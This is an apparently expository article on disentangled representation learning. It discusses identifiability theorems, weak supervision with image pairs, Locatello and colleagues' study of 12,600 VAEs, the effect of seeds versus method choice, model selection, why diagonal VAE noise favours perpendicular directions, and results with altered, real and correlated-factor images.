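The theorem and Darmois's construction both assume that observations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Real data often have more structure, such as an order in time, which can rule out the mixed alternatives.

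Time order helps because it places more requirements on a solution. If two sources are independent of each other over time, source 1 now must be independent of source 2 at every earlier moment, and mixtures of the sources generally violate some of these requirements. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti describe a 2017 proof by Hyvärinen and Morioka that sources are identifiable, up to their order and a monotonic rescaling of each, if they are sufficiently non-Gaussian and each depends enough on its own past.

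A second observed variable (an auxiliary variable), such as a class label or the time segment of the observation, can also help a learner find the true factors. Suppose two Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in the morning, but the second has variance 0.25 in the afternoon. Mixing them with the matrix A from the example gives variables that are independent in the morning but have a correlation of 0.6 in the afternoon, so a learner that knows the time of day can reject them as the true sources. If only the averages of the sources differ between morning and afternoon, the mixed variables are independent in both periods and the learner cannot reject them.

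Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind. It assumes that the sources are independent given the auxiliary variable, that different source values always give different noise-free observations, and that some smoothness conditions hold. If the auxiliary variable changes both the mean and the variance of each of n sources, then 2n + 1 suitably different values of it are enough to identify the sources up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The theorem excludes Gaussian sources whose means alone change.

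To test this, the same team generated five artificial sources whose distributions changed between 40 time segments, passed them through a neural network and trained several models on the output. The model given the segment labels recovered the sources with an MCC above 0.95. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE did not recover them well. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem also covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. The theorem therefore does not formally apply to dSprites, where every pixel is black or white.

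For images, the best-studied extra information is pairs of images that share some factors. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed when various kinds of partial labelling guarantee disentanglement, including labels for some of the factors and pairs of images that match in a known factor. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) then showed that a learner does not need to know which factors the images in a pair share.

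In their model, a generator g makes the first image from factors z. A random set S of d − k factors keeps its values, the other k factors get new random values, and g makes the second image from the result. The learner sees both images but not S. The theorem assumes that:

- the factors are independent and all follow the same continuous distribution, which also supplies the new values;
- g is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth;
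- for every factor i, two random draws of S have a positive probability of having i, and only i, in common;
- the learner knows k and has unlimited pairs.

Under these conditions, every model of the same form that reproduces the distribution of pairs is disentangled, meaning that each latent is an invertible function of exactly one true factor and each factor has its own latent. Only the order of the latents and the particular invertible functions remain undetermined.

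The white square shows why pairs help. If the square moves straight up from 0.5 to 0.9 between two images, one original factor changes and the other stays the same, as the model requires with k = 1. Both new factors change, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.18), so the mixed model cannot produce this pair with k = 1.

With more factors, pairs that all share the same set S only separate the shared factors, as a group, from the changed ones. Varying S across pairs separates the factors within each group. For example, if some pairs share factors 1 and 2 and others share 2 and 3, factor 2 is the only one common to both sets, so it must have its own latent.

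The condition on overlaps limits how few factors can change in a pair. Two sets of d − k factors, chosen from d, have at least d − 2k in common, so they can overlap in exactly one factor only if k is at least (d − 1)/2. For the five factors of dSprites, at least two would have to change in every pair. The theorem as stated therefore excludes pairs that differ in one factor, but its reasoning still covers them, because a single changed factor is already a group of one.

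This case matters because Locatello, Poole and colleagues got their best results when few factors changed. Their main method, Ada-GVAE, is a β-VAE trained on pairs of images. It compares the encoder's outputs for the two images, treats the latents that differ least as shared, and averages them. On dSprites, its median DCI Disentanglement was 0.48 and its median MIG was 0.27, against 0.30 and 0.18 for β-TCVAE, the best of the six unsupervised methods on both scores. A variant that differed only in how it averaged the shared latents got 0.29 and 0.12, no better than β-TCVAE.

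Pairing therefore helped, though the size of the gain depended on details that the theorem does not cover. The experiments also departed from its assumptions, since the benchmark factors are discrete and the method had to estimate k for each pair. Even the better method's median of 0.48 is far below 1. The theorem covers a perfect fit to unlimited pairs, and a network trained for a limited time on finite data can fall well short of that.

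## What did the study of 12,000 models find?

The six methods might find the true factors in practice despite the theorem. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training each method about 2,000 times under the same conditions and scoring every model. They concluded that random seeds and hyperparameters seem to matter more than the choice of method, and found no reliable way to recognise a good model without labels. The evidence for the first conclusion is more mixed than its wording suggests.

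### How the study worked

The study covered 12,600 models (1,800 per dataset), one for each combination of 6 methods, 6 regularization strengths, 50 random seeds and 7 datasets. Repeating it would take about two and a half years on one graphics processor of the time, or a little under two hours per model.

"Strength" refers to a different quantity in each method:

| Method | What the strength sets | Values tried |
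|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | weight β on the KL penalty | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | final value of the target capacity C | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| FactorVAE | weight γ on the total correlation | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
| β-TCVAE | weight β on the total correlation | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II | weight on covariances between latents | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

Locatello and colleagues set these values before running anything and did not add any after seeing the results. They wanted a range wide enough to contain useful settings for every method, including settings the methods' inventors had suggested. They acknowledged that some methods might have done better with other values.

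Models trained on the same dataset differed only in method, strength and seed. Every encoder had four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and every code had ten latents. All models trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 64 images with the same optimizer.

This uniformity meant that some methods were trained differently than in their original papers. Kumar and colleagues had trained DIP-VAE on batches of 400 images, and Chen and colleagues had used batches of 2,048 for β-TCVAE, whose estimate of the total correlation depends on the batch. Locatello and colleagues cited Chen's tests, in which smaller batches did little harm. They also wrote all the methods and scores from scratch because few official implementations existed.

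The study has limits, most of which the team listed. It covers only images with a few independent factors whose values are all equally common. It also uses only one kind of network, so it can't show how much the choice of network matters compared with the choice of method.

The 2020 version by Locatello and colleagues, which includes MPI3D's real photographs and the Interventional Robustness Score, covers more than 14,000 models.

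### Did the methods make the latents independent?

The team first checked whether the penalties worked. For each model, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the codes of 10,000 images and calculated its total correlation. A high value is a clear sign of dependence, but the measure detects only linear dependence, so a low value does not prove independence.

The total correlation of the noisy codes that the decoder receives generally fell as regularization strength increased. The total correlation of the encoder's means, however, rose substantially in β-VAE and β-TCVAE, and to a lesser extent in FactorVAE. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, as one would expect, because its penalty applies directly to the covariances of the means.

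The encoder's noise can account for the gap. Suppose the means of two latents have a variance of 0.01 each across images and a correlation of 0.9. If the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.99 to each, the noisy latents have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.009, so their correlation is 0.009. The total correlation of a two-dimensional Gaussian is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, which gives 0.83 nats for the means and about 0.00004 for the noisy latents. A strong KL penalty pushes latents towards this state, in which nearly all the variance is noise.

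The team computed every score from the means, so a method can fully meet its objective and still be scored on correlated latents.

### How much did the method matter?

Locatello and colleagues separated the effects of method, strength and seed by running two regressions for each dataset and score. The first predicted each model's score from its method alone, which amounts to guessing the average score of that method. The second used the combination of method and strength, which gives 36 groups of 50 models. They measured the share of the variation in scores that each regression captured. Models in the same group differ only in their seed, so the seed accounts for the variation that the second regression doesn't capture. With 1,800 models per dataset, 36 groups would capture only about 2% of the variation by chance.

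Averaged over all datasets and scores, the method captured 37% of the variation, and method and strength together captured 59%. The seed therefore accounted for the other 41%. These are the results for dSprites:

| Score | Method alone | Method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 29% | 59% | 41% |
| FactorVAE | 47% | 54% | 46% |
| MIG | 26% | 72% | 28% |
| DCI Disentanglement | 41% | 77% | 23% |
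| Modularity | 29% | 39% | 61% |
| SAP | 31% | 56% | 44% |
| Average | 34% | 60% | 40% |

The regularization strength matters much more for some scores than for others. Knowing it adds 46 points for MIG but only 7 for the FactorVAE score, for the same models. Someone tuning β-VAE by MIG would find that the choice of β mattered a great deal, but with the FactorVAE score they might decide that it hardly mattered.

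On average, the seed and the regularization strength together account for 63% of the variation and the method for 37%, which supports the team's conclusion that seeds and hyperparameters matter more than the method. Separately, though, the seed accounts for 41%, only slightly more than the method, and the strength adds 22 points, which is less than the method.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The next table averages the published percentages over the six scores:

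| Dataset | Method | Added by strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| dSprites | 34% | 26% | 40% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Cars3D | 24% | 16% | 60% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 13% | 68% |

On SmallNORB and Scream-dSprites, the choice of method explains nearly two thirds of the variation, so the conclusion is wrong for these two datasets. A likely reason for the large share on Scream-dSprites is that AnnealedVAE performed poorly there. One failing method is enough to produce a large share, even if the other five are hard to tell apart.

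The share of variation explained also depends on which scores are averaged. The 2020 text repeats the figures of 37% for method and 59% for method and strength together, but the percentages that Locatello and colleagues published with it average about 43% and 64%. Most of the increase comes from the Interventional Robustness Score. For this score, method explains 71% of the variation on average, and method and strength together explain 90%, so the seed has little influence. DIP-VAE-I consistently got lower values on it than the other methods, which probably accounts for much of the method's share. Without this score, the averages over eight datasets are 38% and 60%, close to the original figures.

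These shares also depend on the strengths the team tried. If they had included extreme values that ruin a model, strength would have explained more of the variation, and method and seed less. The boundary between method and strength is also partly arbitrary. β-VAE and β-TCVAE are both ordinary VAEs when β = 1, so two of the 36 settings are the same model under different names. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE also share an objective, with γ = β − 1, but the team tried values equivalent to γ from 0 to 9 for β-TCVAE and from 10 to 100 for FactorVAE. Because these ranges don't overlap, the regression may count some of the effect of strength as an effect of method.

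On Cars3D, method and strength together explain only 4% of the variation in BetaVAE scores. The seed could make a large difference, or all the models could have scored almost the same, with the remaining differences being noise. The percentage is consistent with both because it doesn't measure how large the variation is.

Locatello and colleagues found no method that was consistently best. The six methods' score ranges overlapped heavily, although some methods reached higher maximum scores on particular datasets. Even on SmallNORB, where the choice of method matters most, a researcher would need labels to learn which method to use.

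The effect of the seed is easiest to see within a single method. The team compared the 50 FactorVAE models at each strength on Cars3D and found that in many cases a good run at a bad strength beat a bad run at a good one. A rough calculation shows how often this could happen on dSprites, where the seed accounts for 40% of the variation. Suppose that one setting is better than another by one standard deviation of all the scores, which is a big difference, and that scores within each setting follow a bell curve. One run of the better setting would still score below one run of the worse setting about 13% of the time. On Noisy-dSprites, where the seed accounts for 68%, this would happen about 20% of the time.

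### Could anyone pick a good run without labels?

People can't get around the variation between seeds by training fifty models and keeping the best one, because every score needs labels for the true factors. Locatello and colleagues therefore argued that people should not use the scores to tune the methods either, since anyone who has that many labels could use them in training and should then compare the result with supervised methods. They also argued that it is not enough to show that one setting from a fixed list got a high score with one particular seed, because this proves that a good model exists but does not help anyone find it.

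They looked for three kinds of help that do not need labels for the new data.

**Rules of thumb for the strength.** The team plotted the median score over 50 seeds against the strength for every method and dataset. They found no consistent pattern, such as "higher is better" or "the middle values are safe". Even a reliable rule would only have identified a good strength, and the user would still have to tell good seeds from bad.

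**Quantities available during training** include the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the full VAE objective and the total correlation. Unlike a rule for choosing the regularization strength, they could in principle identify individual good runs. Locatello and colleagues compared how these quantities and the disentanglement scores ranked the models, and found some correlations but no clear pattern across datasets. This fits the theorem, since a model with mixed factors can reproduce the images just as well as one with separate factors. In the 2020 version, they noted that the Interventional Robustness Score was a partial exception, because it was more closely related to the training quantities on most datasets. However, it correlated poorly with the other disentanglement scores.

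**Settings that worked elsewhere.** A researcher could tune a method on dSprites, where labels are free, and use the same settings on new data. The median scores of the settings correlated strongly and consistently only between dSprites and Color-dSprites. To measure how much a user would gain, the team ran 10,000 trials of the following kind:

1. Draw a dataset, a score and one of the 50 seeds at random.
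2. Look at the models trained with that seed on that dataset, and note the method and strength of the one with the highest score.
3. Train with that method and strength using another seed, and compare the result with a model drawn at random from all methods and strengths. (The team had already trained all the models, so they only had to look them up.)

They made the comparison in step 3 on the same dataset or a different one, and with the same score or a different one. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model:

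| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A setting chosen at random would do at least as well in about half of the trials, so the baseline for these figures is 50%. The best case, 80.7%, relies on labels for the dataset the user cares about, and even then the chosen setting did worse than a random model in almost a fifth of the trials. On a different dataset, it kept about 30% of its advantage over chance, and when both the dataset and the score changed, it kept about 16%. The 2020 version, which includes MPI3D, has nearly the same figures: 81.9% in the best case, 59.6% on a different dataset, 62.1% with a different score, and 52.7% when both changed.

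These trials may slightly understate how well reusing settings works. Each one picked the best of 36 settings using a single seed, so some of the chosen settings were probably lucky. A careful user would average over several seeds before choosing, but would still have to pick a seed on the new dataset.

Locatello and colleagues concluded in the 2019 paper that transferring settings "does not seem to work". They were slightly more positive in their 2020 commentary, where they told practitioners that transfer across datasets may help them choose hyperparameters, but repeated that it cannot separate good training runs from bad ones.

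### Two proposed remedies

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Watters and colleagues, 2020) proposed choosing models by how well they agree with each other. The procedure trains the same method at the same strength with several seeds, then compares each latent in one model with each latent in another over the same images. A pair of models scores high if every active latent in one has a single counterpart in the other, ignoring order and sign. The models that agree best with the others rank highest. The reasoning is that there are many ways to mix the factors but few ways to separate them, so runs that mix the factors will usually mix them differently.

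They tested this on 5,400 models from six methods and reported that it performed about as well as the scores that use true factors. If that holds more widely, it addresses the large study's most discouraging finding, because it can rank individual runs without labels. The ranking also makes the randomness of training useful, since it measures the differences between seeds.

Agreement between runs is only evidence of consistency, because something in the network or the data could steer every run towards the same wrong mixture of factors. The theorem implies that no test on images alone can exclude this. The success on 5,400 models suggests that runs that agree have mostly found the true factors for these networks and image sets, but this is not guaranteed for new data, where nobody can check. The method also takes several times as much compute, because the user has to train several models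 for each setting. In the 2020 version, Locatello and colleagues suggested it as a way to select stable settings.

The other remedy is to use a small number of labels. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained more than 52,000 models and found that labels for between 0.01% and 0.5% of a dataset were enough to select good models, even when the labels were imprecise or incomplete. In dSprites, 100 images are about 0.014% of the dataset, and a person could label that many in an afternoon.

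That answer is practical only when someone knows what the factors are and can recognise their values, which is easy for the position of a square and much harder for data that people cannot interpret by eye. Locatello and colleagues noted in the 2019 paper that suitable labels may not exist for data that people find harder to interpret than images. Small samples also make the scores noisier, so a few labels may be enough to avoid the bad models but not to find the best one. With 100 examples, the FactorVAE score and the Interventional Robustness Score gave the most repeatable rankings, followed by DCI Disentanglement and MIG.

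### Were the better-scoring codes more useful?

One of the main arguments for disentangled codes was that other programs could learn from them with fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true value of each factor from a model's code for an image. They used logistic regression (a linear classifier) and gradient boosted trees (a more flexible classifier built from many small decision trees), and trained each on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled examples.

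The study measured how quickly a predictor learned by dividing its accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. A predictor that gets 45% right after 100 examples and 90% after 10,000 has a ratio of 0.5. If disentanglement made learning easier, models with higher disentanglement scores should have had higher ratios.

The study did not reliably find that predictors need fewer examples when they are trained on more disentangled representations. It measured this by dividing a predictor's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. On Shapes3D, and to some extent on Cars3D, boosted trees did learn faster from models with higher DCI Disentanglement and MIG scores. Across all the datasets, however, higher scores did not consistently go with higher ratios. Some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios on Scream-dSprites, but only because accuracy was poor at both sample sizes.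 For example, a predictor that gets 30% right after 100 examples and 30% after 10,000 has a perfect ratio of 1.

On all versions of dSprites, and to some degree on Shapes3D, every disentanglement score except Modularity rose with accuracy at predicting the factors. On other datasets, such as Cars3D, the relationship was weak or absent. Where it existed, it may not have been due to disentanglement, because some of the scores partly measure how much information the code contains. A code with more information about the factors allows better predictions of them, whether or not it keeps them separate.

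There are two good reasons to be cautious about the negative result. Few of the 12,600 models were well disentangled, so the study provides little evidence about what a well disentangled code would do. The task was also a weak test, because a flexible predictor can learn to unmix two factors, and disentanglement concerns how a code stores information more than how much it stores. Locatello and colleagues made this second argument in the 2020 version and said that tasks which depend on how the information is stored are more likely to benefit.

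In 2019 the researchers wrote that they knew of no earlier work that convincingly showed disentanglement to be useful. In 2020 they cited two studies that some of them had helped to write. One found that disentangled codes let a program learn abstract visual reasoning, in which it has to work out how the factors change over a sequence of images, from fewer examples. The other used disentanglement to limit the influence of a sensitive property, such as a person's gender, on a prediction, even when nobody had recorded that property. The benefits went with high values on particular scores, such as DCI Disentanglement and the FactorVAE score, so a high value on a different score might not bring them.

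For the models in the 2019 test, a higher disentanglement score did not reliably indicate that a predictor would need fewer examples to recover the factors. Whether a code is useful for another purpose would require a separate test.

### How recent papers handle seeds

The large study used 50 seeds per setting, which is more than most teams can run for a new method. Two papers from 2026 took very different approaches.

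Sumba and colleagues built their image generator in two versions, one with the β-VAE penalty and one with the β-TCVAE penalty. For each version and dataset, they trained ten models with different values of β, the strength of the penalty, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the scores. This is much more informative than a single run, and it avoids picking the best β after seeing the scores. But because β varied between the ten models, a reader cannot tell how much of the standard deviation comes from β and how much from the random seed.

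The spread between runs helps show which of the paper's comparisons are meaningful. On Cars3D, the β-TCVAE version had the best FactorVAE score in the paper, 0.977 ± 0.027, followed by an older generator called DisDiff with 0.976 ± 0.018. With ten models, the uncertainty of the mean is about 0.009, so a lead of 0.001 is meaningless. On Shapes3D, the same version had a DCI Disentanglement of 0.828 ± 0.054, against 0.613 ± 0.114 for an ordinary β-TCVAE. That difference is nearly twice the larger of the two spreads and is unlikely to be due to chance. The example pictures in the paper come from the best run, so users should not expect typical results to look like them.

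Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, added a term to the VAE objective that rewards each latent for taking a wider variety of values across the dataset. Shi trained each variant once on dSprites, using the same random seed for all the models. The abstract reports a FactorVAE score of 0.891 for the best variant, compared with 0.847 for a standard β-VAE. The body of the paper is more cautious. It reports reconstruction errors from 28.5 to 46.2 for the five β-VAE variants, but Shi declined to claim that their order was significant on the basis of a single seed.

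Shi's results also illustrate that reconstruction error is a poor guide to disentanglement. For two of the variants, Shi chose the weight of the new term with a ten-trial automatic search that minimised reconstruction error. One of them had the lowest error of the five, 28.5, but also the lowest FactorVAE score, 0.845. The other had an error of 40.4, worse than the standard β-VAE's 29.7. The variant with the highest error, 46.2, had the second-highest FactorVAE score, 0.880.

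One run of each model is not enough to tell whether the improvement from 0.847 to 0.891 came from the new term or from the seed. In the β-VAE results that Sumba and colleagues quote for comparison, FactorVAE scores have a standard deviation of 0.039 on Cars3D and 0.091 on Shapes3D. If the spread on dSprites is in that range, Shi would need between 7 and 35 runs of each model before a gap of 0.044 reached twice its standard error.

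## Did good scores depend on regularities in the synthetic images?

By the theorem, infinitely many mixed codes fit the images as well as the true factors do. If VAEs were equally likely to learn any of these codes, a latent that followed only one factor, such as a shape's size, would be rare, yet the better models in the large study had many. Research from 2019 onwards found that the way VAEs add noise favors some codes over others, and that regularities in the standard image sets make the favored codes tend to match the true factors.

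### How independent noise picks out directions

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) starts from the fact that, in theory, a VAE's objective has the same value for every rotation of the codes. The decoder can undo any rotation without changing the pictures, and the KL penalty does not change either.

In practice, the encoder outputs one standard deviation per latent, so the noise in one latent is independent of the noise in the others. This is a diagonal posterior, meaning that the noise has a covariance matrix with zeros everywhere off the diagonal. Designers presumably chose it because it is easy to compute. It breaks the symmetry, because rotating independent noise of unequal sizes makes it correlated, and the encoder cannot produce correlated noise. Burgess and colleagues had already suspected that this mattered. Rolínek and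 colleagues worked out how:

1. Early in training, the latents split into two groups. Some become pure noise, which the decoder ignores, and the others carry information with very little noise. On dSprites, a formula that assumes this split stayed within 3% of the true KL penalty for more than 90% of training.
2. For the informative latents, the penalty depends on the noise only through −ln σ². A fixed penalty therefore fixes the product of the σ's. The encoder can make one latent more precise only by making another less so.
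3. Noise in the code causes errors in the picture. Let J_j be the list of changes in every pixel when latent j increases slightly. For small noise, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2=\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\|J_j\|^2$$

4. With the product of the σ's fixed, this sum is smallest when every latent contributes the same error. The minimum then depends only on the product of the lengths ‖J_j‖.
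5. Rotating the code changes the vectors J_j but not the volume of the box they span. The product of the lengths is never less than that volume, and equals it only when the vectors are perpendicular.

Their example has a decoder with two latents, x and y, and three output values of 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. The squared lengths of the decoder vectors are 50 for x and 3 for y, so the error is 50σ_x² + 3σ_y², and its minimum for a fixed product σ_xσ_y is 24.5σ_xσ_y. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the minimum to 52.4σ_xσ_y, although the rotated model can produce exactly the same outputs. The original vectors are nearly perpendicular, and a rotation that made them exactly perpendicular would lower the minimum slightly, to about 23.2σ_xσ_y.

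Principal component analysis also chooses perpendicular directions, and ranks them by how much the data vary along each. The proof by Rolínek and colleagues covers only the fact that the directions are perpendicular. Two years later, the same three researchers proved that a fully linear VAE aligns the same way as principal component analysis. For an ordinary VAE, the resemblance holds only around each image.

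This helps with disentangling if the true factors change the picture in perpendicular ways and by different amounts. On dSprites they often do. For example, Duan and colleagues point out that moving a shape typically changes more pixels than resizing it. But moving a square to the right changes as many pixels as moving it up, so the local argument favors the horizontal and vertical directions no more than two perpendicular diagonals. It therefore does not explain why β-VAE assigned one latent to horizontal position and one to vertical.

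### Removing the restriction on the noise

To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE whose encoder could output correlated noise. They scored it with a variant of MIG and measured how far each decoder's directions were from perpendicular. Lower distances are better, and a random decoder scored 1.86.

| Model on dSprites | Disentanglement score | Distance from perpendicular |
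|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder, no noise | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.62 |

Without the restriction, the β-VAE did about as badly as a plain autoencoder. The same happened on an artificial dataset that embedded a flat square in three dimensions, where the score fell from 0.99 to 0.71. Repeated runs of the standard β-VAE on dSprites scored higher when their directions were closer to perpendicular, so the mechanism seems to explain some of the difference between seeds.

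Later work put the argument on firmer ground. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, proved that when the decoder is almost free of noise and the encoder is as good as possible, the VAE objective approaches

$$\log p(x)\;-\;\Big(\sum_j \log\|J_j\|-\log|J|\Big)$$

where |J| is the volume that the vectors J_j span. The bracket is zero if they are perpendicular and positive otherwise, so it acts as a penalty. The proof assumes that the code has as many dimensions as the image, which is untrue of the benchmark models. In their experiments, VAEs recovered the true factors when the process that made the data met the same condition. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) derives an exact link between diagonal noise and the decoder's derivatives, but it holds only on average over the codes that the encoder produces for an image. The paper suggests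 that this looseness may explain why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently.

### Altering the images while keeping the factors

If VAEs succeed because the factors line up with directions of pixel variation, disrupting that alignment should make them fail. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) disrupted it in dSprites and Shapes3D in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*. They trained β-VAEs with several seeds and picked the runs with the highest MIG (disentangled) and lowest MIG (entangled). Then they trained another network to turn each image's true factor values into a faint pattern. Adding this pattern to the image was meant to make it easier to reconstruct from the entangled run's code and harder from the disentangled run's. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, no pixel could change by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D.

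The pattern depends only on the factor values, so the factors, their independence and the labels all stayed the same. Zietlow and colleagues then trained each method from scratch on the altered images. As a control, they also trained on images with random pixel noise of the same maximum size. The table shows the mean MIG over ten seeds:

| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Random noise | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Random noise |
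|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Random noise did no harm on Shapes3D, but the altered images lowered β-VAE's score almost to the 0.06 of a plain autoencoder. DCI Disentanglement fell less, from 0.73 to 0.43 for β-VAE. The evidence is weaker on dSprites, because random noise alone lowered most of the scores, and it hurt FactorVAE more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues think noise hides the less important factors in dSprites, such as orientation, because they change few pixels.

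PCL (permutation contrastive learning) is the only method in the table that is not a VAE. It learns from the order of images in a sequence and comes from Hyvärinen and Morioka's 2017 work on sources that depend on their own past. Its scores hardly changed, so the altered images still contained enough information to find the factors. This does not show that PCL is better in general, because it had information about time order that β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE lacked. SlowVAE also used time order, and its designers had proved its model identifiable, but its score still fell from 0.53 to 0.13 on Shapes3D. A proof of identifiability evidently does not determine which regularities a network uses in training.

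Retuning the methods did not help much. Very strong regularization recovered some of the loss, but only after the models had begun to switch off latents they needed to encode all the factors.

Zietlow and colleagues also looked at four entangled β-VAEs trained on the original Shapes3D. All four mixed wall colour with orientation in nearly the same way: in the plane of two latents, the angle encoded the colour and the distance from the centre encoded the orientation. This is a problem for the proposal to select models by agreement between runs, which assumes that entangled runs mix the factors differently.

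### From simulated to real images

The altered images were designed to make VAEs fail, so they cannot show how VAEs cope with ordinary changes. MPI3D was built to test one such change, from rendered images to photographs. Gondal and colleagues mounted 3D-printed objects on a robotic arm inside a closed, evenly lit box and photographed every combination of six colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 positions of each of two joints. They then rendered the same scenes twice, once crudely and once so realistically that the images are hard to tell from the photographs. They trained 270 models, using the six methods with five strengths and three seeds on each of the three versions.

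Models scored much higher on the kind of images they had trained on. Encoders trained on either kind of simulation got low MIG scores on the photographs. FactorVAE models trained on the crude simulation could not reconstruct the photographs at all. Those trained on the realistic simulation usually got the background colour, camera height and arm position right but often got the object wrong. Settings carried over better than encoders. A method and strength chosen in simulation beat a random choice on the photographs 72% to 78% of the time.

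*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports that β-TCVAE had a FactorVAE score of 0.58 both when trained and tested on realistic simulation and when trained and tested on photographs. The score fell to 0.36 when the encoder was moved from simulation to photographs, and to 0.34 when it was moved the other way. Photographs were therefore no harder for the method itself, but an encoder trained on one kind of image did much worse on the other.

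The errors also fit the pixel-variation explanation. The best models separated camera height, background colour, object size and the two arm movements, though imperfectly. They did poorly on similar shapes, such as pyramids and cones, and similar colours, such as olive and brown. Gondal and colleagues suggested this was because those factors change the pixels less.

MPI3D tests only some of the differences between real and synthetic data. It includes the flaws of real cameras and surfaces, but its factors are still independent and appear in every combination.

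### When the factors are correlated

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) tested models trained on images whose factors were not all independent. Its example of correlated factors is foot length and body height, which people can imagine varying separately but which usually go together. The team trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them with the same six unsupervised methods as before. In each training set, they correlated one pair of factors by making combinations rarer the further they were from a diagonal line. The spread around the line was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 of the factors' range, and a smaller spread gave a stronger correlation.

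They measured how hard it was to separate the two factors using the latents, with higher values meaning more entanglement:

| Dataset and correlated pair | Spread 0.2 | Spread 0.4 | Spread 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair at spread 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
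| MPI3D: the two arm joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets, where even uncorrelated pairs were fairly entangled. In models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data, one latent typically varied along the diagonal, so that size and angle changed together, and another varied along the short direction across it. These are the directions principal component analysis would give for the two factors.

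Better training would not help. A VAE's prior has independent latents, so a model with one latent for size and one for angle would generate every combination of the two, including those that hardly occur in the data. Träuble and colleagues gave a short proof that if the factors are correlated and the prior is not, a model can match the data perfectly only if its latents are entangled. In the 2019 theorem, disentangled and entangled models fit equally well, but when the factors are correlated, the entangled ones fit better.

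Standard disentanglement scores over all the factors were not enough to reveal the problem. The model with the best DCI score out of 180 still mixed size and angle. A linear regression on the two mixed latents, fitted with only 100 labelled images, reduced the entanglement of the Shapes3D pair from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave a perfect DCI score, even when factors were strongly correlated. Features planted for a sparse autoencoder can also be correlated, since the experimenter decides how often they appear together.

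### Leaked answers or a suitable bias?

These results may mean that the benchmarks' design helped the methods find the right factors. The benchmarks' makers chose factors that each change the image in a distinct way, varied them independently, and ranked methods whose noise favours that kind of structure. Zietlow and colleagues' main hypothesis was that all unsupervised VAE methods succeed by exploiting the same regularity. If this is true, it may help explain why the six methods' scores overlapped so much.

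The other reading is that disentangling has to work this way, since Locatello and colleagues had concluded that it needs a bias that suits the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) goes further and treats perpendicular effects as part of the definition of a factor. It proves that factors are identifiable, up to order and rescaling, if they are independent, at most one is Gaussian, their effects on the data are perpendicular everywhere, and some smoothness conditions hold.

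The white square shows how this excludes the mixed alternatives. With the square at (0.5, 0.9), increasing the first of the two mixed factors moves it right and slightly up, and increasing the second moves it right and slightly down. These directions are only about 47 degrees apart, so the second decoder breaks the rule. But perpendicularity alone is not enough. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be written as horizontal and vertical coordinates or as a distance and an angle. Both descriptions have perpendicular effects, so preferring one requires a further assumption, such as independence.

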